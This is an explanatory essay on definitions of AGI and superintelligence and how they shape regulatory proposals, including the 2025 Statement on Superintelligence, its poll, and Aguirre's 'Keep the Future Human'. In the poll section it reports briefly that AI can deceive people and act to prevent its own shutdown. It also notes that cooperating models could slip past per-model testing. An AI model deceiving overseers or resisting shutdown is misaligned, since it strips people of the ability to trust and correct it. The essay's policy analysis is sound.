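# How AI-risk advocates define AGI and superintelligence, and why the difference is used to argue for regulation

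## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs roughly all human cognitive tasks at human level. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all of those tasks. Neither term has a settled definition, and authors disagree even about whether "human level" means an ordinary person or a top expert. Both terms began among researchers and now appear in bills, a draft treaty, a public petition and a commercial contract. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often use them in legal demands. Some want governments to stop development short of AGI, while others want to prohibit only superintelligence. How much either demand would forbid depends on the wording.

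Narrow AI, unlike AGI, does only one kind of task. AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the best scientists can. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, though not necessarily well. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can summarise the literature on a protein and write code to analyse a laboratory's measurements, but it may do one well and the other badly. An AGI could do all the desk work of a researcher in that laboratory, including learning an unfamiliar method and noticing when to ask a colleague for help. A superintelligence could plan a new drug, from molecule to clinical trial, better than all the companies in the industry working together, though the trial would still have to wait for human bodies to respond.

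AGI can do a wider range of tasks than narrow AI, and superintelligence differs from AGI mostly in how well it does them.

### Where the words came from

The usual reference for "superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. In 1998 he had defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Both definitions appear in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The 1998 definition compares the machine with the best human brains, while the 2014 one compares it only with "humans" but requires it to exceed them "greatly". Neither mentions goals, independence or danger, so an intellect could satisfy both without ever doing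 anything unasked.

The earliest known use of "AGI" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned of a coming arms race. His definition covers AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes this definition in a briefing.

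*Nanotechnology and International Security* is mostly about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build copies of themselves and then build weapons. If the stock of machines doubles with every generation, a state that starts one generation late has half its rival's arsenal, so each side has a strong reason to start first. Advanced AI matters to the argument because it could run the whole process without people. Gubrud thought that stability would require arms control with intrusive verification and, eventually, an integrated international security system. The term AGI was therefore tied to a call for international control from the start, although Gubrud worried about states attacking one another and hardly at all about machines escaping human control.

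Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing Gubrud's work and suggested it as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper Legg co-signed. The book described AGI as having some self-understanding, "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it. For Legg and Goertzel, the phrase named a research goal. Companies then adopted that goal, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Strategists took up the phrase after the companies did. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), part of a research programme called the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, uses it in the context of international security, roughly as Gubrud did.

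Policy writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the US Marine Corps University website, introduces its subject as "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and then gives a definition very close to Bostrom's. A reader who learned the terms there would see no difference between banning superintelligence and banning AGI.

### The "Levels of AGI" scheme

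Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale. Their 2023 paper, *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a useful one needs two dimensions: performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it can do that well). The examples below come from the paper and show the field as it stood in 2023.

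| Level | Performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
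| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this cell is "ASI" |

The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

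Definitions of AGI fall at very different levels of this scale. Two researchers argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGIs, which puts AGI at level 1. Legg's description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits level 2. Morris and colleagues placed the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. They expected many of the concerns about existential risk to emerge at levels 4 and 5, and thought that below level 3 the risks probably come more from what people do with the system.

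However, they did not settle how broad a system's abilities must be, and the paper contains no list of tasks or pass mark. They guessed that a system would have to succeed on a very high percentage of tasks, probably short of 100, since individual people also fail at some things and still count as generally intelligent. That is reasonable for research, but a court would need a more specific definition.

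Burnell and colleagues fill part of that gap by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposing to test AI systems and people on the same unpublished tasks. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 group was "skilled adults". The medians of the two groups can differ widely on tasks that require training most adults never had, so the term "median human" needs to specify which group it refers to.

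### Superintelligence according to *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of the upper end. Its fourteen authors all work at Google DeepMind, and three also have a university affiliation. They include Legg and Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate. The paper defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with level 2 of the older scale, though elsewhere it refers to the median of today's humans, without that scale's restriction to skilled adults.

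They define superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all domains of human interest, a higher bar than the 2023 scheme set. The system has to beat large, well-organised groups of experts, not just every individual person. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and tools could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then asking it.

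There is a wide gap between the two definitions. A system that performs at expert level in every domain, but no higher, would count as more than AGI and less than ASI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is arguably a form of superintelligence too, but they do not subdivide further because their purpose does not require it. Legal proposals do need finer distinctions, because some of the most-discussed thresholds, such as Anthony Aguirre's "full AGI", fall within this gap.

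*From AGI to ASI* makes two further points that complicate a sharp division between AGI and superintelligence. Current models already exceed people at many things, so the first AGI will be superhuman in some areas from the start. A superintelligence may also consist of millions of copies of a system working in parallel, or emerge from a large group of AGIs that cooperate well. If so, a rule that requires testing each model separately could miss a superintelligence made up of models that are individually no more capable than AGI. Genewein and colleagues also insist that a superintelligence would have limits. It could not send signals faster than light, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments that cannot be simulated.

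Behind their terms stands a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. Imagine every task that a computer program could set, from noughts and crosses to running a simulated economy. In each one the system receives observations, chooses actions and collects rewards. Its score is the sum of the rewards it can expect over all of these tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more:

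$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $\mu$ is a task, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the system's expected reward on that task, and $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a task with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. A chess engine scores poorly because it earns rewards on only a few of the many tasks in the sum, while a system that learns quickly in unfamiliar surroundings scores well.

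Nobody can compute the score, because the list of tasks is infinite and there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge two objections in principle. Average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters in the actual world, and the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks. They use the measure loosely, to support treating intelligence as a continuum that extends well past the human level. I find it persuasive for that purpose, but only in the limited sense that nothing in the mathematics puts a ceiling at the human level.

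It also doesn't mark where AGI begins or ends, so a legislator looking for a threshold has to go back to comparing AI with people.

### Four questions that separate the definitions

LawAI's review counts 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty definitions of AGI and seven of superintelligence. Those seven range from an AI "significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects" to one as far above humans as humans are above insects. Another defines superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI, so any ambiguity in the meaning of AGI carries over. Most of the differences among definitions concern four questions: whom the AI must outperform, on how many tasks, whether it must be autonomous or able to improve itself, and whether it is defined by its abilities or its consequences.

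The definitions so far compare AI with the median adult, the median skilled adult, the best individual, or a research field of tens of thousands of people. These human standards also rise over time, because people perform better with better tools and education. This is the second reason Genewein and colleagues compare AI with human experts from a fixed year.

The number of tasks a definition requires matters because AI systems are better at some tasks than others. A system that outdoes every mathematician and programmer but learns poorly from experience on the job may well be an AGI if the definition requires "most" cognitive tasks, but not if it requires all of them. People also disagree about whether to include physical work. Morris and colleagues leave it out, whereas the psychologist Gary Marcus included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his tests, which takes a robot. If a law required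 all tasks, a developer could point to one remaining weakness to keep a system outside the law, however dangerous its strengths were.

Goertzel's book and OpenAI's charter include autonomy in their definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate it on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent, because a developer may choose to limit the autonomy of a very capable system. Fewer definitions require self-improvement, but *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) reserves the label "AGI" for systems that show sustained, autonomous self-improvement, which it compares to "superintelligent" performance. Others would describe such self-improvement as the way AGI becomes superintelligence. Much of the worry about AGI is that this transition could be fast, because a system that can automate AI research might produce its own successor.

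Definitions by consequence classify an AI by its effects in the world. One entry in LawAI's list requires "machine superintelligence" to be able to bring about revolutionary economic advances across many sectors. The businessman Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million. Such tests are concrete and avoid disputes about the nature of intelligence. But Morris and colleagues point out that law or custom may keep a capable system out of use, so that its economic effect lags behind its ability. These definitions are nearly useless to someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe, because they apply only after the effects have appeared.

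### Why the choice of term matters in law

A statute's definitions determine whom the law binds and what an agency may enforce. LawAI notes that courts in many countries read terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "advanced AI" as specialists do. The review gives two examples of wording that failed. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with the threshold set at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding this threshold, so officials had to revise it six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

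Both laws used a proxy that stopped matching what their drafters cared about, and "AGI" could become a similarly poor proxy. According to the review, the term is ambiguous and hard to test for, and it draws attention to whether one system has become fully general when the harm may come from a narrower system with one dangerous skill. The review also offers a decent reply to the charge of ambiguity, which is that environmental law exists even though nobody can say exactly where "the environment" ends. The familiar terms are also useful for democratic debate, because several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and the public can reasonably ask whether it wants them to, even if the attempt is likely to fail.

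That defence is more useful in debate than in drafting regulation. For regulation, the review leans towards definitions based on specific dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at building new AI systems. But no one can be sure that a list of dangerous capabilities is complete, and testers may find a capability only after the model exists.

### Training compute and FLOP

Some proposals avoid the problem of testing by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The export rule of the 1990s instead measured a computer's speed, in operations per second. Under one definition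 in LawAI's list, a model is "frontier AI" if its training compute exceeds a figure such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a realistic order of magnitude for an AI processor, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many operations, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need 116 days.

A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. But compute is also a proxy, and the level of capability it corresponds to changes over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and they cite other work with an estimate nearer six. At the lower rate, performance that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today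 would take under 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years from now. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which a count of training operations doesn't include. A training limit meant to hold capability constant would therefore have to fall each year, whereas the export limit had to rise as ordinary computers improved.

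## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, published a one-sentence petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

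In a paragraph of context above the petition, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and reports that many leading AI companies want to build it in the coming decade. It lists concerns that range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The institute says the petition is meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. When a view is common knowledge, the people who hold it know that others do too, so they have less to fear from voicing it.

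The signatories rarely sign the same letter. Chase Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (now dated 2026 on the institute's website), names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry.

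The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000. The statement's website showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, however, a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website showed 134,015. The lower number is safer to cite because it is more recent and comes with a breakdown.

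### From a named model to a category

Two and a half years earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a blunter letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was then about a week old. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter also called for dedicated regulatory authorities, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, and Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives a later count of over 33,700.

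Anyone training a model could compare it with GPT-4, at least roughly, although the institute did not define "more powerful". But a limit tied to one product affects competitors unequally. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and gave its rivals, some of which employed signatories, time to catch up. Such a limit also becomes outdated, as a permanent one set at GPT-4's level would by now forbid most of the models people use at work.

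The term "superintelligence" is not tied to any company, and its threshold does not drop as products improve. Targeting superintelligence also delays a ban's effect on AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, points out that the statement's most vocal critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during those years. Mowshowitz signed the 2025 statement but had declined to sign the 2023 letter. He now thinks the letter did lasting damage, because opponents used it for years to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must want an immediate pause.

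The disadvantage is that a ban on *developing* superintelligence has to catch a project before it succeeds, so a regulator would have to judge from plans, or from a weaker system, what the project will turn into. Mowshowitz reads the statement as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. That reading is sensible, but it replaces a dispute about definitions with one about probabilities, on which experts differ enormously. If superintelligence can emerge from a large group of cooperating AGIs, as Genewein and colleagues think possible, the action that causes it could be putting existing models to work together rather than a training run.

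The 2025 statement also shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who wanted the 2023 pause to last beyond six months would have had to argue for an extension, whereas the 2025 prohibition would remain until those who want superintelligence have met both conditions. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe the 2023 letter as an attempt to use large-scale training as a choke point for the technology, and the 2025 statement as an attempt to keep one path of development from becoming irreversible and forcing out the others.

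### Keeping the tools

The institute contrasts superintelligence with AI tools, which it defines as controllable systems that solve specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education. It argues that tools can provide most of what people want from AI, such as better medicine and cheaper energy, so banning superintelligence would mean giving up little. This distinction allows the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore to call for the rapid development of powerful tools while condemning superintelligent machines as dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the same case without appealing to religion.

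The record of narrow AI gives some support for this. The computer scientist Cal Newport observes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that systems for studying proteins or driving cars have very little to do with the large language models behind chatbots. Slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore affect only one branch of AI research. For instance, a ban on superintelligence would not cover AlphaFold under any definition of the term.

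General-purpose models are hard to classify. Many people would call a chatbot a tool, but the training that makes it better at reading medical papers may also make it better at planning, persuasion and writing software. The institute does not specify how capable a model can become before it no longer counts as a tool, or estimate what people would give up by stopping development at that point.

The signatories also disagree about what "superintelligence" means and whether to develop it. Bengio talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treats the prohibition as a stage in reaching it. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to develop it at all. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt takes the companies' "superintelligence" to mean systems that imitate humans, groom children and serve advertisements, which is a complaint about products already on sale. Jon Wolfsthal, a former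 official of the US National Security Council, wrote about AGI in his endorsement.

Even the press release defines superintelligence differently from the statement. In it, Hardin describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, omitting the statement's "significantly" and replacing its "essentially all". A system that narrowly beat everyone at two thirds of tasks would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the statement's. Journalists further blurred the distinction between superintelligence and AGI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the target as AI vastly more capable than humans, but SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to suspend work on AGI.

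This imprecision is acceptable in a petition but not in a law, because the statement's wording would leave an AGI with the abilities of a median human legal. Some advocates, including the institute's executive director Anthony Aguirre, want to stop earlier, at AGI. Several American bills cite the statement.

The institute takes its definition from what the companies say they want to build, so sceptics who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have to explain why companies are spending so much money on it. A signatory writing in Asia Times argued that superintelligence "isn't just hype" but a strategic goal with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. This is a good answer to the accusation that campaigners invented the idea, though the spending shows only that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and expensive projects have failed before.

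The companies can also change how they describe their projects. Fletcher and Khan regard company definitions as political tools, citing Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", which would far exceed human performance but work "in service of people". Microsoft could claim that the institute's objections do not apply to such a system. A legislator would need a definition that applies regardless of what the companies call their projects.

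### What the poll asked

The institute released an opinion poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises them. The pollsters surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national population. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

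The pollsters described the systems to respondents without using the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. In describing superhuman AI, the pollsters added that many researchers think the step from expert-level AI could take only months or even weeks, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

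Respondents then said how each kind of AI should be developed, if at all. Bryson Gillette classed people as "not bought in" if they said it should never be developed, or only after it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. It classed those who said it should be developed through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible, as "bought in".

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
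|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The 34%, 12% and 11% are the published totals minus the published shares. Each column adds up to 96%, and the remaining 4% were presumably unsure.

The 64% in the institute's publicity is the sum of the top two figures for superhuman AI. It fits the statement fairly well, except that nearly half of these people want no superhuman AI under any conditions. The distinction between expert-level and superhuman AI is very useful to the signatories but made only a modest difference to the public. Opposition rises from 57% for expert-level AI to 64% for superhuman AI, and only 18% of those who oppose superhuman AI take a softer view of expert-level AI. An advocate of stopping at AGI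 could therefore cite this poll with almost as much justification as the institute.

The 73% figure comes from a separate question, in which respondents rated several approaches one by one. It is the share who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 12% opposed. About as many supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Respondents could support all of these, so the figures show broad support for regulation but not which kind people would choose.

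The 5% is the weakest of the three headline numbers. The institute presents it as support for the status quo, but those respondents chose "as quickly as possible", and someone who thinks the present situation *is* normal business would have picked the other option. Answers to the rating question also suggest a higher figure. Among the 15% of respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about current AI, 39% supported unrestricted development, and those supporters alone make up nearly 6% of the whole sample.

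Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% result to announce that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes the 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes, the 16% whose position was ambiguous and the 4% outside every category. If a race means going as fast as possible, 95% did not choose one, but that does not mean they all oppose one. The finding that 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI is also evidence against his claim. The poll supports the claim for 64% of Americans, which is still a clear majority.

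According to Bryson Gillette, people who know more about AI are more cautious about it. Among high scorers on the quiz, 72% opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who were alarmed about AI to begin with were more likely to score high. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown.

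The general direction of the results is probably right, since other pollsters have found similar results. In April 2025 Quinnipiac University found that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards, and 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

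### A demand without a test

The institute does not explain how anyone would recognise superintelligence, who would enforce the prohibition or what a developer would have to stop doing. Mowshowitz recounts the argument that followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and predicted that any concrete version of it "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, but that such coordination would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he considered worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

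The essayist Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of values can be useful because people can work out specific plans once they know that many others care. He also asked why Ball's version of enforcement would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, arguing that its supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

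Tegmark's comparison is fair for a petition, but it doesn't help much with a statute. Legislators can set a minimum working age, and inspectors can check it in existing factories. Superintelligence has no comparable number, and inspectors would have to act before it existed. Ball's dilemma is too stark, however. States restrict many dangerous technologies without giving a world body unchecked power, as another of his critics pointed out, though none of those cases required stopping every capable developer everywhere.

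### Whether anyone could meet the conditions

Ball also wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence. He objected to the clause about waiting for proof of safety, because he did not see how existing research could continue in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, had assumed that this clause was a concession to people like Ball.

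The worry has some substance, because if scientists need experiments on increasingly powerful systems to learn how to control superintelligence, a strict prohibition could block the work that might one day allow it to be lifted. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but they would have to agree that the lessons carry over to much stronger ones before the prohibition could end.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The best available reply is Russell's comment in the press release that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Nobody expected television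 to cause extinction, so it is reasonable to ask for more reassurance about this technology.

Russell describes a milder rule than the one he signed. A regulator can assess whether safety measures are adequate. In the pharmaceutical model that the poll's respondents liked, companies develop a drug and test it under supervision, and the regulator then decides whether they may sell it. The statement would forbid developing superintelligence until there is both scientific agreement and public consent. The institute does not specify how much public support counts as "strong" buy-in or which country's public would have to give it. By the poll's classification, 16% of Americans are now bought in to superhuman AI.

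Whether a permanent ban would be a failure depends on which signatory one asks. Harari and Moore think superintelligence is unnecessary, so they would lose nothing. Fry believes it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never reach a consensus on how to control it, and the conditions for lifting the ban could never be met. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to build AI that is incapable of harming people, so for him the conditions are a research programme. The 2023 letter listed human cloning and the modification of inheritable genes among the technologies that society had already paused. Those restrictions have lasted for decades in many countries, which suggests that a pause with no end date can become an established ban without anyone deciding that it should.

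### The charge of hype

A different group of critics objects to talking about superintelligence at all. The dispute goes back to the 2023 letter, whose first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. It called on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes these critics as agreeing with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but finding them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype".

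In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops this complaint into a theory. Ordinary hype promises results soon and collapses when they fail to arrive, whereas "deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise and investors stay interested. On this account, warnings of extinction serve the same purpose as promises of abundance, because both present AGI as immensely powerful and more or less inevitable. They also cast the people building it as guardians of humanity. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such fears "wishful worries", imagined threats that distract from urgent problems.

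*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the argument to superintelligence, which it treats as a distraction from the concentration of wealth and computing power already under way. Companies do sometimes use alarming warnings as advertising. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, describes their warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is more moderate. It accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that researchers have limited resources and should deal with more urgent harms first.

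The statement can fairly be accused of repeating the companies' claims, since it takes both the goal and the ten-year timescale from them. But it is harder to see how it serves them. A company benefits if people believe its product will be enormously powerful, but probably not from a law against making it. Belsunces Gonçalves might answer that fear of AGI tends to justify control by a few large firms. Some licensing schemes could well have that effect, but a prohibition that applies to those same firms is a poor example of it. His theory also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about this. In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch criticises AI's leading proponents for treating superintelligence as inevitable. The institute agrees with the critics on this point, since its call for prohibition assumes that people can choose not to build superintelligence.

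These critics mostly assert their empirical claim about distraction without supporting it. In the institute's poll, 66% saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever creates it, so worry about extinction had evidently not displaced worry about power. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because they are concerned about legislators' time and research money, which a poll cannot measure.

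The two camps can agree about what companies should do. Newport, for example, considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he blames much of the harm AI causes today on reckless experiments in pursuit of it. He wants the labs to drop that goal and make useful products.

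## Keep the Future Human, a proposal to stop before AGI

Seven months before the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, its executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposed stopping before AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) urged governments to "close the Gates" to both AGI and superintelligence, and to steer the industry towards tools that people can control. He published the essay as his own opinion, not the institute's. He attaches numbers to many of his rules, which makes his proposal easier to test than the institute's petition.

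### A graded scale instead of "human level"

Aguirre has two objections to defining AGI as AI at "human level". People differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, so there is no single level for a machine to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine may have some strengths without others that tend to accompany them in people. Even if someone fixed a human level for every ability, an AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others. He says AI was far ahead in arithmetic and memory but lagged in abstract reasoning. Elsewhere in the essay he treats multi-step reasoning as essentially solved, which suggests how quickly AI's strengths and weaknesses were changing.

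He still wants thresholds, because AI starts to affect society differently at certain points. His scale for general-purpose AI has four grades, which he describes as points on a continuum. The examples date from March 2025, when o1 and o3 were OpenAI's newest models that reason at length before answering.

| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive ("weak" AGI) | tasks at average human level, sometimes better | o1, Claude 3.5 |
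| Expert-competitive ("partial" AGI) | most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | possibly o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| Full AGI | roughly all human intellectual tasks, autonomously, at or beyond expert level, with efficient learning | none |
| Superintelligence | far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise | none |

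Aguirre compares a human-competitive system to a smart but limited temp, who makes people more productive without always improving their work. An expert-competitive system would produce new knowledge and technical work that people could rely on, and would rarely make silly mistakes. Full AGI would be far more capable, and he asks readers to imagine it as the ten most competent people they know combined into one tireless worker who speaks a hundred languages and costs less than the minimum wage. It could run a company, or manage diagnosis, clinical trials and staffing at several research hospitals at once. It could also run a crime syndicate that blackmails thousands of people simultaneously. He describes superintelligence as, at minimum, a large number of such AGIs, well coordinated and running at 100 times human speed.

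*Keep the Future Human* is inconsistent in places about its definitions. In the text, full AGI performs at or above the level of the *top* human expert, but the table says only "expert". The lowest grade is set at the level of the average human in one passage and of the typical professional in another. The average adult can't do an accountant's job, so a regulator would have to know which was meant.

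### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

For legal purposes, Aguirre relies more on another definition, which expands AGI to "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A system is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in this sense, and AlphaFold as intelligent but not general.

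Only humans combined all three properties when he wrote, and he considers that combination the most dangerous. A narrow system stays within a predictable field, and a weak one can't do expert work. Autonomy worries him most of the three, he explained in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025). Control requires human input and autonomy is the ability to act without it, so he calls the two "almost antithetical". An assistant that needs regular instructions works at its user's pace. If it doesn't need them, its owner can run it at fifty times human speed, or run fifty copies at once, and nobody can follow the work.

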